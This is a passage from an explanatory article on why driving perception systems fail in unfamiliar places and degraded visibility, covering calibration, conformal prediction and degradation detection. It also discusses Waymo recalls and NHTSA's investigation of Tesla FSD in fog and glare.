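A detector can also fail on a clear day if the street differs from the ones it trained on, and how it fails depends on what is unfamiliar. If a pickup truck in another country is longer and taller than any vehicle in the training images, the detector tends to find it but get its size or distance wrong. The detector may have no class for a sofa lying in the road, so it either mislabels the sofa or outputs nothing. Traffic cones are individually familiar, but a row of them slanting across a motorway changes where a car may drive, and a system can detect every cone and still drive between them.

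### Familiar objects that look different

The classic experiment on vehicle size is *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which trained lidar detectors on each of five driving datasets and tested them on the other four. The German dataset came from the area around Karlsruhe. The American dataset with the starkest result came from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. On unobstructed cars within 30 metres in that American dataset, the German-trained detector had an average precision of 11.9%, against 85.3% for a detector of the same design trained on the American data. When the scoring compared the predicted and true boxes only as seen from above, the figures were 45.2% and 90.1%.

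That difference between the two ways of scoring suggests that the detector found many of the cars but drew their boxes inaccurately. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was above 70%. Suppose a car is 5 metres long, and a detector trained on smaller cars centres its box perfectly but makes it 4 metres long, 10% too narrow and 10% too low. Seen from above, the overlap is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, which counts as correct. In three dimensions, it is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 65%, which counts as both a miss and a false alarm, although the box is only half a metre short at each end of the car.

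The best-selling vehicle in the United States at the time was a 5-metre pickup, and in Germany it was the 4-metre Volkswagen Golf. Correcting for the average car size raised the three-dimensional score on nearby cars by 41.4 percentage points. Size explained most of the errors but can't explain all of them, because the lidars also differed between datasets.

A single camera can turn a wrong size into a wrong distance. An object's height in the image is proportional to its real height divided by its distance. A network that expects vehicles 1.9 metres tall and meets one of 1.5 metres would, from this cue alone, place it at 63 metres when it is really at 50, and the car would brake late. (Networks use other cues too, such as where the wheels touch the road.)

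Camera detectors still lose accuracy in cities they weren't trained on. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on Singapore streets and tested it in Boston, where its mean average precision was 10.2, compared with 16.5 for the same design trained on both cities. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the second detector had more than twice as many training images and may have trained on some of the test scenes. But pretraining on synthetic images in the visual style of Boston raised the Singapore detector's score to 13.1, while synthetic images in the style of Singapore raised it only to 11.2. Some of the loss therefore comes from the look of the city, meaning its buildings, vegetation and light.

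A network can detect a road sign correctly and still get its meaning wrong. The Japanese stop sign is a red triangle pointing downwards, a shape that means "give way" in many other countries. In *GeoDrive-Bench*, Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026) gave vision-language models multiple-choice questions about street scenes in six countries. These models are networks pretrained on huge collections of images and text, and they answer questions in words. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97.0% of the American perception questions correctly and 16.4% of the Japanese ones. When the prompt included the relevant Japanese rule, its score on the Japanese questions rose to 82.4% with the same images, so most of the errors can't have come from failing to see the sign.

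Large-scale pretraining evidently does not guarantee local knowledge, though Ma and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and left out closed commercial ones. Adding a rule to the prompt is not a safe fix either, because accuracy fell noticeably when the rule did not match the scene. This suggests that the models follow the text without checking it against the picture.

### Places a network has memorised

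Some driving systems, called end-to-end models, use a network that turns sensor data directly into a planned path. They have no separate object detector to score, so researchers test whether the planned path would hit something or leave the road. NAVSIM, a popular benchmark for these models, is flawed because its training and test places overlap. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) reports that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Poh and colleagues redrew the split to remove the overlap, retrained the models, and compared the old and new versions on the same 7,941 scenes, none of which either version had trained on. Scores range from 0 to 100.

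| Planner | Trained on the original split | Trained on the geographic split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | −6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | −3.4 |
| Baseline without sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 | −1.5 |

Most of the six-point loss came from plans that failed completely. For DiffusionDrive, the share of scenes with a score of zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. The loss was 6.9 points where the original training drives had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere. The models trained on the original split had memorised the streets well enough to predict the road layout outside the cameras' view almost as accurately as the layout inside it.

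Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, reached the opposite conclusion. When they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data, its score on Pittsburgh scenes rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. Some of their test scenes were re-rendered from viewpoints off the recorded route. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with the other two planners and found a loss of about 11 points. DrivoR's score also fell in their main comparison, so the choice of planner alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Memorisation seems real, but its effect may depend heavily on the test.

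In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner trained only in Boston had a collision rate of 0.01% there and between 0.10% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore, at least a tenfold increase. But the Boston figure probably makes the planner look better than it is, because the standard split of the dataset, nuScenes, has heavy geographic overlap between training and evaluation data.

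More varied training data should help, and some evidence suggests that variety matters more than volume. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, trained predictive models on recorded traffic and measured how far scenes in Miami and Austin departed from the models' predictions, a quantity called "surprise". Mean surprise was 0.228 for training on a mixture of 63,000 scenarios from two datasets and 0.264 for training on 200,000 scenarios from one dataset, even though the test scenes came from that same single dataset. Surprise isn't an error rate, so it is hard to say how much this gain would matter in real driving.

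### Objects absent from training

A detector compares each candidate with a fixed list of classes. Many detectors convert the raw scores z into shares with the softmax formula:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

The sum runs over all the known classes plus "background", so the shares always add up to 1 and none is left for "something else". Suppose the sofa's raw scores are 2 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 3 for background. The shares are then 24%, 9% and 67%, and the detector outputs nothing. If a boxy outline raises the car score to 4, the share for car becomes 71% and the sofa gets a box labelled "car". If the vehicle is about to hit the sofa, a wrong label is much better than no detection because the planner will at least brake for a car, though it may also predict that the sofa will drive away. In detectors that score each class separately, the classes don't compete, so an unknown object may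 score low on all of them and fall below the threshold.

Training can make this worse. If nobody has labelled a discarded box in a training image, the loss counts it as background, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model doesn't detect it.

Little is known about how often this happens on real roads. *2COOOL* (2025), the proposal for a workshop on such hazards, notes that the standard driving datasets have fixed classes and don't explicitly test novel obstacles. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses five specialised benchmarks that do, some with animals and unusual vehicles and others with boxes and debris. But these benchmarks score methods for flagging unfamiliar pixels and don't measure how often an ordinary detector misses an unfamiliar object such as a sofa.

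Lidar partly avoids the problem, because a sofa reflects its pulses however a network classifies it. Many driving systems therefore also estimate which parts of the road are occupied, without identifying what occupies them. They can still miss small debris. At a resolution of 0.1 degrees, neighbouring lidar points 100 metres away are 17 centimetres apart, so a box 20 centimetres high may return only one or two rows of points. They can also miss flood water, because it lies flat on the road.

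### Two robotaxi recalls

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and described the defect as slowing but not stopping.

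On that account, the fault was in planning, and perception worked at least well enough to justify stopping. The word "potentially" leaves some room for doubt. Judging the depth of opaque water from its surface is difficult, and the filing doesn't state what depth, if any, the system had estimated. But the planner didn't stop, although it could have done so without a depth estimate.

A second recall that year involved familiar objects in an unusual arrangement. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs on six occasions in April and drove past them into planned motorway roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributes these seven errors to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the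 construction zone, or both. The Phoenix errors were therefore failures of perception, while the California errors involved perception, planning or both. The software update addressed both possible causes and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone.

Roadworks are likely to cause such failures because they are rare in training data and each site has its own layout. Still, some of what a network learns from roadworks in one city carries over to others. In *Dash2Sim* (2026), a driving model trained on roadworks from a single city improved in most of the 17 test cities, including some absent from its training.

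### Drivers on unfamiliar and familiar roads

People misread foreign signs too. *Eye-Tracking Evaluation of Exit Advance Guide Signs in Highway Tunnels* reviews earlier studies in which participants looked longer at unfamiliar signs and showed poor understanding of signs from other countries. At 100 km/h, a driver who looks at a sign for an extra half-second travels another 14 metres, and may miss the next sign or a braking car in that time. Drivers who don't know a road tend to go more slowly, which gives them more time to read signs but can be dangerous in fast traffic. The same review suggests that their lower speed may be linked to a higher accident risk.

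Familiar roads also carry risks. *The Real-World Effects of Route Familiarity on Drivers’ Eye Fixations*, a study from Changsha in China, cites research that links familiar routes to distraction, higher speeds and shorter gaps to the car in front. One of the cited studies measured familiarity by distance from home and found that drivers were more prone to accidents on roads they knew. However, people do much of their driving near home, so they would have many of their crashes there even if familiarity made no difference. According to *Representing Route Familiarity Using the Abstraction Hierarchy Framework*, studies also define familiarity loosely, often as little more than how frequently someone has driven a route. This evidence is too weak to conclude that either familiar or unfamiliar roads are safer overall.

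Human and network errors are most alike for signs, where both Ma and colleagues' models and the drivers abroad detected the sign but got the rule wrong. They differ in attention, because a driver's attention changes as a street becomes familiar, while a network processes the thousandth trip exactly as it processed the first.

### What carries over to a new place

A driver who has never seen a sofa on a motorway will still brake for one, because the driver can see that a solid object about two metres wide is in the lane without needing to identify it. People also infer what they can't see. A ball rolling out between parked cars suggests that a child may follow, and workers in orange jackets suggest a closed lane even where the sign has fallen over. Detectors with a fixed list of classes largely lack both abilities, but this is less clearly true of recent models.

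Models can describe scenes in unfamiliar countries fairly well, but they have more trouble deciding how to drive there. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot-4K*, trained a small vision-language model on driving videos from China alone and tested it in Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States and other countries. It identified the main road users correctly 83 to 84% of the time, compared with 86% for the same model trained and tested on all regions. Its scene descriptions also scored above 90 out of 100 everywhere, but they follow a simple template of weather, road type and number of lanes, so these scores are less impressive than they look. It chose the right driving behaviour only 12 to 13% of the time, compared with 29.5% when all regions were included in training, which is still poor.

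End-to-end models have also driven in places that were new to them. The British company Wayve reports in *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) that a single model drove in 90 cities in 90 days without detailed maps or retraining, and that the company had no earlier data from 14% of those cities. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, later put the total at more than 500 cities. This is evidence against the view that networks can only repeat their training routes. But a human supervised the driving, and Wayve doesn't say how often the supervisor had to intervene, which is needed to judge how well the model drove on its own.

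There is less evidence on nameless obstacles. *2COOOL* calls models pretrained on internet-scale data a promising direction, but does not yet support this with a miss rate. The robotaxi in San Antonio perhaps showed half of the ability to handle such obstacles. It detected a problem with the road and slowed down, as a cautious driver would, but then drove into the water.

### Maps and restricted service areas

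One remedy is to keep cars off unfamiliar streets. A high-definition map records lanes, kerbs, crossings, signs and traffic lights to within centimetres, and the operator keeps its cars inside the mapped area. The perception system then mainly has to find what moves and what has changed.

An experiment by Löwens and colleagues, who removed a planner's cameras, shows how much a map can supply. With only its speed, acceleration and a navigation command, the planner scored 72.9 on NAVSIM. Adding a high-definition map raised this to 86.6, and adding stored camera data from earlier drives through the same place raised it to 91.1. The planner with working cameras scored 93.7, so most of the benchmark can be solved without seeing the traffic. In 21 simulated safety tests with extra vehicles inserted into the scene, the planner with stored memories scored 28.1, compared with 53.8 with cameras and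 39.2 with neither cameras nor memories. The result is a little like a commuter driving a familiar road from memory and not noticing a lorry, though 21 tests are few.

Maps also help a planner adjust to local roads. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated driver to imitate people in Boston. It reached its goal in 42% of scenarios in Singapore, where people drive on the left, and in over 90% after practising by trial and error in a simulator built from Singapore's map. Such practice may make the local map unnecessary in training. In *TerraZero* (2026), a policy that had learned by trial and error on American maps alone drove about as realistically in Singapore as one whose training included Singapore (scores of 0.747 and 0.748), apparently because it had learned to follow whatever lanes it was given. Both simulators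 supplied the positions of lanes and vehicles directly, so the studies tested planning but not perception.

However, a map records past conditions, and the flood in San Antonio and the roadworks in Phoenix had changed the roads since they were mapped. Maps are useful for spreading a correction. On the day of the flood, Waymo used map changes and weather-related controls to keep its whole fleet away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. It also suspended service in San Antonio for a time, as Transport Topics (2026) reported. A mistake by one human driver does not change how 3,791 others drive by that evening. But Waymo imposed the restriction after a car had driven into the water, and an operator can only exclude conditions that it has thought of or run into.

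## Confidence scores and the failure to notice a degraded view

If a detector's confidence fell along with its accuracy in fog, the car could slow down or warn the driver. But the scores can stay high on inputs that look nothing like the training data, or drop so low for a real pedestrian that the system treats the pedestrian as background. Drivers also misjudge their own vision, especially at night, but a driver in thick fog can tell that it is foggy. A detector outputs only boxes and scores, so a warning about the view itself has to come from a separate check.

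### Where the score comes from

In detectors that score each class separately, the weighted sum in the last layer gives a raw score z for each class, which the sigmoid function converts to a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The network's last layer outputs a number z, which a sigmoid function converts to a confidence score p between 0 and 1. A z of 0 becomes 0.5, a z of 2 becomes 0.88 and a z of 4 becomes 0.98. When the object is present, a common training loss is −ln p, which is 0.13 at z = 2. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles z to 4 and cuts the loss to 0.02, although the network is no better at telling pedestrians from signposts. A large network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can therefore keep lowering its loss just by becoming more confident. Its scores are then higher than its accuracy on new images justifies.

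The formula also doesn't measure how closely an image resembles the training images. A hypothetical detector shows how this can cause errors. Its only feature, v, is the strength of its response to an upright outline. In the training images, v is about 3 for pedestrians and about 1 for background, and training has produced the formula z = 2v − 4.

| Input | v | z | Pedestrian score |
|---|---|---|---|
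| Typical pedestrian in training | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Typical background in training | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Reflective post lit by headlamps | 6 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| Pedestrian at 50 m in the roadside fog | 0.66 | −2.68 | 0.06 |

The post is unlike anything in the training images, yet it gets the highest score because it lies far out on the pedestrian side of the boundary. The pedestrian in fog keeps 22% of the clear-air edge response and scores lower than ordinary background. In effect, the detector assigns a 94% probability to nobody being there. Real networks combine many features, so their scores don't always rise or fall this neatly, but their final step also scores an input by its position relative to a boundary, without measuring how closely the input resembles the training images.

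### Calibration error

A detector is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the detections it scores at 0.9 are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the detections into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of detections:

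ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |share correct_b − mean confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a detector produces these 100 detections on a foggy morning:

| Confidence | Detections | Mean confidence | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

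The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The detector is overconfident in every bin, and most of the error comes from the detections with the highest confidence scores.

Mahin and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of their five detectors, all trained on clear days. Faster R-CNN's ECE rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. DETR's was 0.44 in clear weather and reached 0.58 at night. The three YOLO models stayed much better calibrated.

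ECE covers only the detections a network makes, so a good ECE for YOLO doesn't account for the people it missed. YOLO11m found only 36% of the people in the night images. In the invented table, 61 detections are correct. The ECE would be 0.15 whether the images contained 61 pedestrians and the detector found them all, or 122 and it missed half.

Pooling weather conditions can also hide a calibration error. For example, a detector might make 1,000 detections with a confidence of 0.9, 990 in clear weather and 10 in fog. If 893 of the clear-weather detections and 7 of the fog detections are correct, the pooled accuracy is 90%, which matches the confidence, although only 70% of the detections in fog are correct.

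### Poor signal and missing training data

A low confidence score can have two causes. The signal may be too poor for anyone to tell what is there, as when the contrast between a dark coat and a dark hedge falls to 2.7%. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training images do not reduce it. Or the image may hold enough information, but the network was not trained on the examples it needed to use it. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data of the right kind does reduce it.

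Fog can cause errors both by weakening the signal and by being absent from the training data. In Panwar and colleagues' 50-metre fog, a detector trained on clear images lost 37 percentage points of recall, and training on fog recovered 34 of them. So missing training data caused about 34 points of the loss, and the weaker signal caused about 3. This split is rough because the fog also hid background clutter, which probably masks part of the signal loss. In thicker fog or at longer range, signal loss would account for a larger share of the lost recall.

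Engineers can reduce uncertainty caused by missing training data by collecting that data before the next software release. Neither this uncertainty nor the kind caused by a poor signal goes away during the drive, though. When the signal is poor, the only options are to slow down, stop or use another sensor.

### Why a miss is hard to flag

If a detector draws a box around a sofa in the road and labels it a car with a confidence of 0.55, other parts of the system can compare the box with a lidar echo, track it from frame to frame or slow the vehicle because the score is low. If the detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box or score for them to use. *TRIM* (2026) calls this failure silent because the planner receives no sign that anything is missing.

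The pedestrian's discarded score is little help, because in fog it may be no higher than the scores of many patches of road, hedge and sky in the same frame. A tracker can help only if the detector found the pedestrian in earlier frames, because a sudden disappearance from an open road then suggests a missed detection.

Misses are also the more common error when the data differ from the training data. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites a test by Oksuz and colleagues of a detector trained on one driving dataset and run on another, with thresholds chosen beforehand on familiar data. It missed 58.1% of the objects, while 13.2% of its detections were wrong. A monitor that examined only the detections would have left the larger problem, the misses, unchecked.

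Some newer monitors try to predict misses from other evidence. *TRIM* summarises a lidar detector's internal activations over a series of frames to predict current or imminent misses. On the nuScenes driving dataset, its monitor separated failures from successes better than an otherwise matched one that used one frame at a time. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor to predict whether the detector has missed a person. The monitor draws on a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, so it doesn't depend entirely on the detector's own signals. That seems sensible, because those signals can't reveal a person whose features the detector failed to extract. But both monitors are themselves trained networks, so they may also fail in weather missing from their training data.

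### Recalibration and ensembles

Recalibration is the easiest way to correct misleading scores. Engineers run the finished detector on labelled images, record how often detections at each score are correct, and fit a rising curve that converts the old scores into those frequencies. For the foggy detections above, the curve would turn 0.9 into 0.7, 0.7 into 0.6 and 0.5 into 0.4, reducing their calibration error to zero.

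However, a rising curve doesn't change the order of the detections. If a signpost scored higher than the pedestrian before, it still does, so recalibration can't make the detector better at telling them apart. The curve also describes the detector only under the conditions in which engineers fitted it. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work by Kuzucu and colleagues on street images with synthetic fog. In that work, an error measure that also takes box position into account fell from 18.5 to 10.0 after recalibration, but fog still made the boxes less accurate.

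Accurate probabilities are valuable because they allow a sensible choice of threshold. Taylor and colleagues let λ be the number of false alarms that a designer would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of being a real object, discarding it has an expected cost of λp and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Keeping it is the better choice when λp is at least 1 − p, which means

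p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

A designer who would accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss keeps every box with a probability of at least 10%. The one-feature detector gives the pedestrian at 50 metres a score of 0.06, so the rule discards the box. If half of all such faint shapes in fog were pedestrians, discarding it would be a bad mistake, caused by the score rather than the rule.

An ensemble addresses missing training data more directly. Engineers train several networks of the same design from different random starting weights and compare their outputs. The networks should agree where training images were plentiful but may disagree where there were none.

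Comparing the scores of several networks can separate uncertainty due to a poor signal from uncertainty due to missing training data. Entropy, H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p), measures how uncertain a score p is. It is 1 bit at 0.5 and 0.29 bits at 0.95 or 0.05. The entropy of the average score equals the average entropy of the individual scores plus a remainder, which measures disagreement between the networks. If four networks all give a smudge a score of 0.5, the total entropy is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero, which points to a poor signal. If two give it 0.95 and two give it 0.05, the average score and total entropy are unchanged, but 0.71 bits of the total is disagreement, which points to missing training data.

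But networks trained on the same images often make the same mistakes. Suppose two more one-feature detectors have learned z = 3v − 6 and z = 1.5v − 2.8. They give the foggy pedestrian scores of 0.02 and 0.14, close to the original 0.06. Because all three scores are low, the ensemble shows little of the disagreement that should have signalled a problem. Even on familiar images, an ensemble can be far too confident. According to Taylor and colleagues, Timans and colleagues used one to draw margins around boxes in COCO, a standard photograph collection, and the margins covered the true boxes 21% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

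### Out-of-distribution detection

An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training data, and one can test for this without identifying what the input shows. A basic method stores the mean and spread of the network's features over the training images, then measures how many standard deviations a new input lies from the nearest known class. Suppose v has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class of the one-feature detector. The reflective post, at v = 6, is then 6 standard deviations from the pedestrians, so the test easily flags it, although the detector gave it a confidence score of 0.9997.

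The pedestrian in fog passes the same test because, at v = 0.66, it is only 0.7 standard deviations from ordinary background. Fog removes features, and a patch with few features resembles the plain road and sky that fill much of every training set. The test can therefore miss faded objects even if it detects strange ones well, which is a serious limitation in poor visibility.

Testing the whole image works better for fog, because a street where everything distant has turned pale differs from a clear one even if each patch looks ordinary. But an unfamiliar image isn't necessarily difficult. YOLO11m, which was trained without fog images, detected cars as well in fog as in clear weather, but was worse at detecting people in fog. An alarm for every unfamiliar image would have gone off on many frames in which the detector found the cars, and it wouldn't have shown where the missed people were.

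### Conformal prediction

Conformal methods try to guarantee an error rate without trusting the network's scores as probabilities. Taylor and colleagues used a version called conformal risk control to limit misses. It needs n labelled calibration images that played no part in training. For each image and each possible threshold τ, one records the share of real objects that the detector misses, and R(τ) is the average of those shares. The method then picks the highest threshold that satisfies

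(n/(n + 1))·R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the largest acceptable miss rate. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, R(τ) can be at most 19.2%. The added 1/(n + 1) allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image.

The guarantee holds on average if the next image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that any of them was equally likely to come last. The confidence scores don't have to be good, but there must be a threshold low enough to meet the limit. If the detector produces no usable box for some objects at any threshold, some limits can't be met.

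Weather breaks the assumption because fog lasts for minutes or hours. A car that drives into a fog bank gets thousands of foggy images in a row, even if fog made up only a small part of the calibration set. Taylor and colleagues measured the effect with the YOLOv8x detector and a 20% limit on missed objects. On DAWN, a set of about 1,000 traffic images taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog when it used a single threshold for all conditions, and it exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. With a threshold calibrated on clear daytime images from BDD100K, it missed 28 to 36% of objects at night.

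Calibrating separately for each condition restored the limit, at very different prices:

| Test images | Misses with a shared or clear-day threshold | False alarms per image with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| DAWN, bad weather | 25.1% in fog | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | 28 to 36% | 43 to 117 |

A car can't brake for 43 false alarms per image, let alone 117. The night result shows that a guarantee on misses can be mathematically sound but useless, because the detector's scores no longer separate objects from background well enough. The method also needs the current condition as an input, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not distinguish fog from other conditions.

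Other work finds the same weakness. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) names weather, lighting and sensor changes as likely violations of the assumption, and reports seeing the effects of a violation when a detector trained on BDD100K was moved to another driving dataset. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested classifiers on changing mixtures of 26 domains. The standard method fell short of its target coverage in some mixtures, while three adapted versions maintained it. Preparing for the worst domain also maintained coverage, but gave far more cautious answers than necessary. An adapted method still needs calibration data that includes something like the new condition, so it offers little protection in kinds of weather that have not been recorded.

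### Measuring the view directly

Degradation detection is a system's check on whether its own sensors can still see well enough. It can avoid object detection altogether. By Koschmieder's law, the difference in brightness between a lane marking and the asphalt shrinks by e^(−βd), so two similar markings at known distances are enough to estimate the fog:

β = ln(D₁/D₂)/(d₂ − d₁)

D₁ and D₂ are the brightness differences at distances d₁ and d₂. If the difference is 60 units at 20 metres and 24 units at 50 metres, β is 0.031 per metre and the meteorological optical range is about 98 metres. This estimate doesn't require a pedestrian or a confidence score. Worn paint, a shadow or a patchy fog bank will distort it, so a real system would have to average over many markings and frames.

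The formula gives the wrong answer for a misted windscreen, which shrinks D₁ and D₂ by the same factor. Their ratio stays the same as in clear air, so the formula estimates zero fog density even though the image is degraded. A second check on absolute sharpness or contrast could catch this. Dirt on a lens is easier to detect in one respect, because a smear stays on the same pixels while the rest of the scene moves past. For glare, a system can count the pixels stuck at their maximum value. This detects saturation but not the fainter haze that a low sun spreads over the rest of the image.

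Knowing that visibility is 98 metres isn't enough to tell whether a detector will work well enough. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) argues that a weather limit is specific to a detector, a population of scenes and a task. Using another detector's limit could reverse the decision about whether to continue, even on identical images. The paper's method needed about 69 measurements on average to find a limit, and met its error targets at that point in 188 of 190 trials. It is still unknown whether such limits apply in natural weather on a new route.

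The check also misses some degraded views and gives false alarms. Suppose a car has a degraded view for 5 of every 1,000 hours. A check that catches 90% of those hours and gives a false alarm in 2% of the rest will warn correctly for 4.5 hours and wrongly for 19.9. More than four-fifths of the warnings would be unnecessary, and drivers would learn to ignore them. Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold or waiting for several seconds of bad images, but both delay the warning. At 100 km/h, a car travels 56 metres in two seconds. If fog hides a stopped car until it is 50 metres away, and the two-second wait starts when that car should have become visible, the warning comes after the impact.

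### The investigation of Tesla's camera-only system

The largest public case about degradation detection concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and sent its cars a degradation detection system in a software update.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona. Tesla reported the crash on 27 June 2024, under a standing order that requires manufacturers to report such cases, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day.

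On 17 October 2024, the American regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of an estimated 2.4 million Tesla vehicles. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024), lists four crashes, including the one in Rimrock, in which a Tesla had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In Krisher's *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024), Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said that the regulator had put the responsibility on the driver in its earlier Autopilot inquiry, but was now examining whether the system could detect hazards at all.

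On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which Transport Topics noted could provide the basis for a recall. The case had grown to nine crashes, one of them fatal, and 3,203,754 vehicles. The 2024 allegation was that the "system engineering controls" failed to react appropriately. The more specific 2026 allegation was that degradation detection failed to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver.

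NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD again did not detect the conditions or gave too little warning. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

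The lost and undetected vehicles fit the mechanism described above. The detector and the degradation check depend on the same cameras, so glare can make the detector miss the car ahead while the check still rates the image as usable. Radar could have provided independent evidence, because a strong echo from a lane that looks empty in the camera image suggests that one of the sensors is wrong. This is an inference about the design, though, and the public documents don't explain why the check failed in any particular crash.

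Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it installed. Affecting a crash doesn't necessarily mean preventing it, and the update apparently would not have changed the other six. NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it. In a companion document of the same date and title, NHTSA opened the engineering analysis and extended its concern to both the original and updated systems. It also added six recent incidents to examine that may be related.

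The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles can't give a crash rate, because it doesn't show how many kilometres the cars drove with FSD engaged in fog or glare. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. A crash investigation also leaves out the drives on which the check warned the driver in time, which biases the evidence against the check.

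### Tesla's position and the months since March 2026

Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, as Krisher reported when the investigation opened. This answers the question of who was responsible for watching the road, but it addresses the alleged defect less well, because a degradation alert is meant to tell drivers when they need to intervene.

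Tesla also says it has largely dealt with glare. On an earnings call in April 2025, it described a "direct photon-counting" breakthrough that it said eliminates the degradation glare causes. If that means giving the network the sensor's raw readings, it could preserve faint differences that ordinary image processing discards. It could not restore detail where pixels had saturated or contrast lost in fog or dust.

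NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, contains 24 requests to Tesla, many of them about the trade-offs in this section. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction and alert the driver, and which conditions it can't recognise at all. For two programs, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, it asks for the training data, thresholds and counts of correct warnings, false alarms and misses. Those counts would provide far more information about the check than nine crashes can.

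In another request, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in a 2024 update, and whether it tested the effect on safety. Nothing in the public file shows that Tesla was responding to too many false alarms, though that would be a natural reason to make an alert quieter. NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public.

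In its letter, the agency lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they match what the system can do. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to someone who had posted that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The agency is concerned that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities or that they needed to act.

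Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on photon-counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes. The requests about the failsafe programs and the change to the alert were still due on 12 August. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no recall, closure of the investigation or public release of the answers.

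Much of the evidence may stay out of public view. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers secret permanently. It said that competitors could use them to improve their own technology and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later answer has no public version because Tesla's request covered all of it.

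## How drivers misjudge speed, distance and hazards
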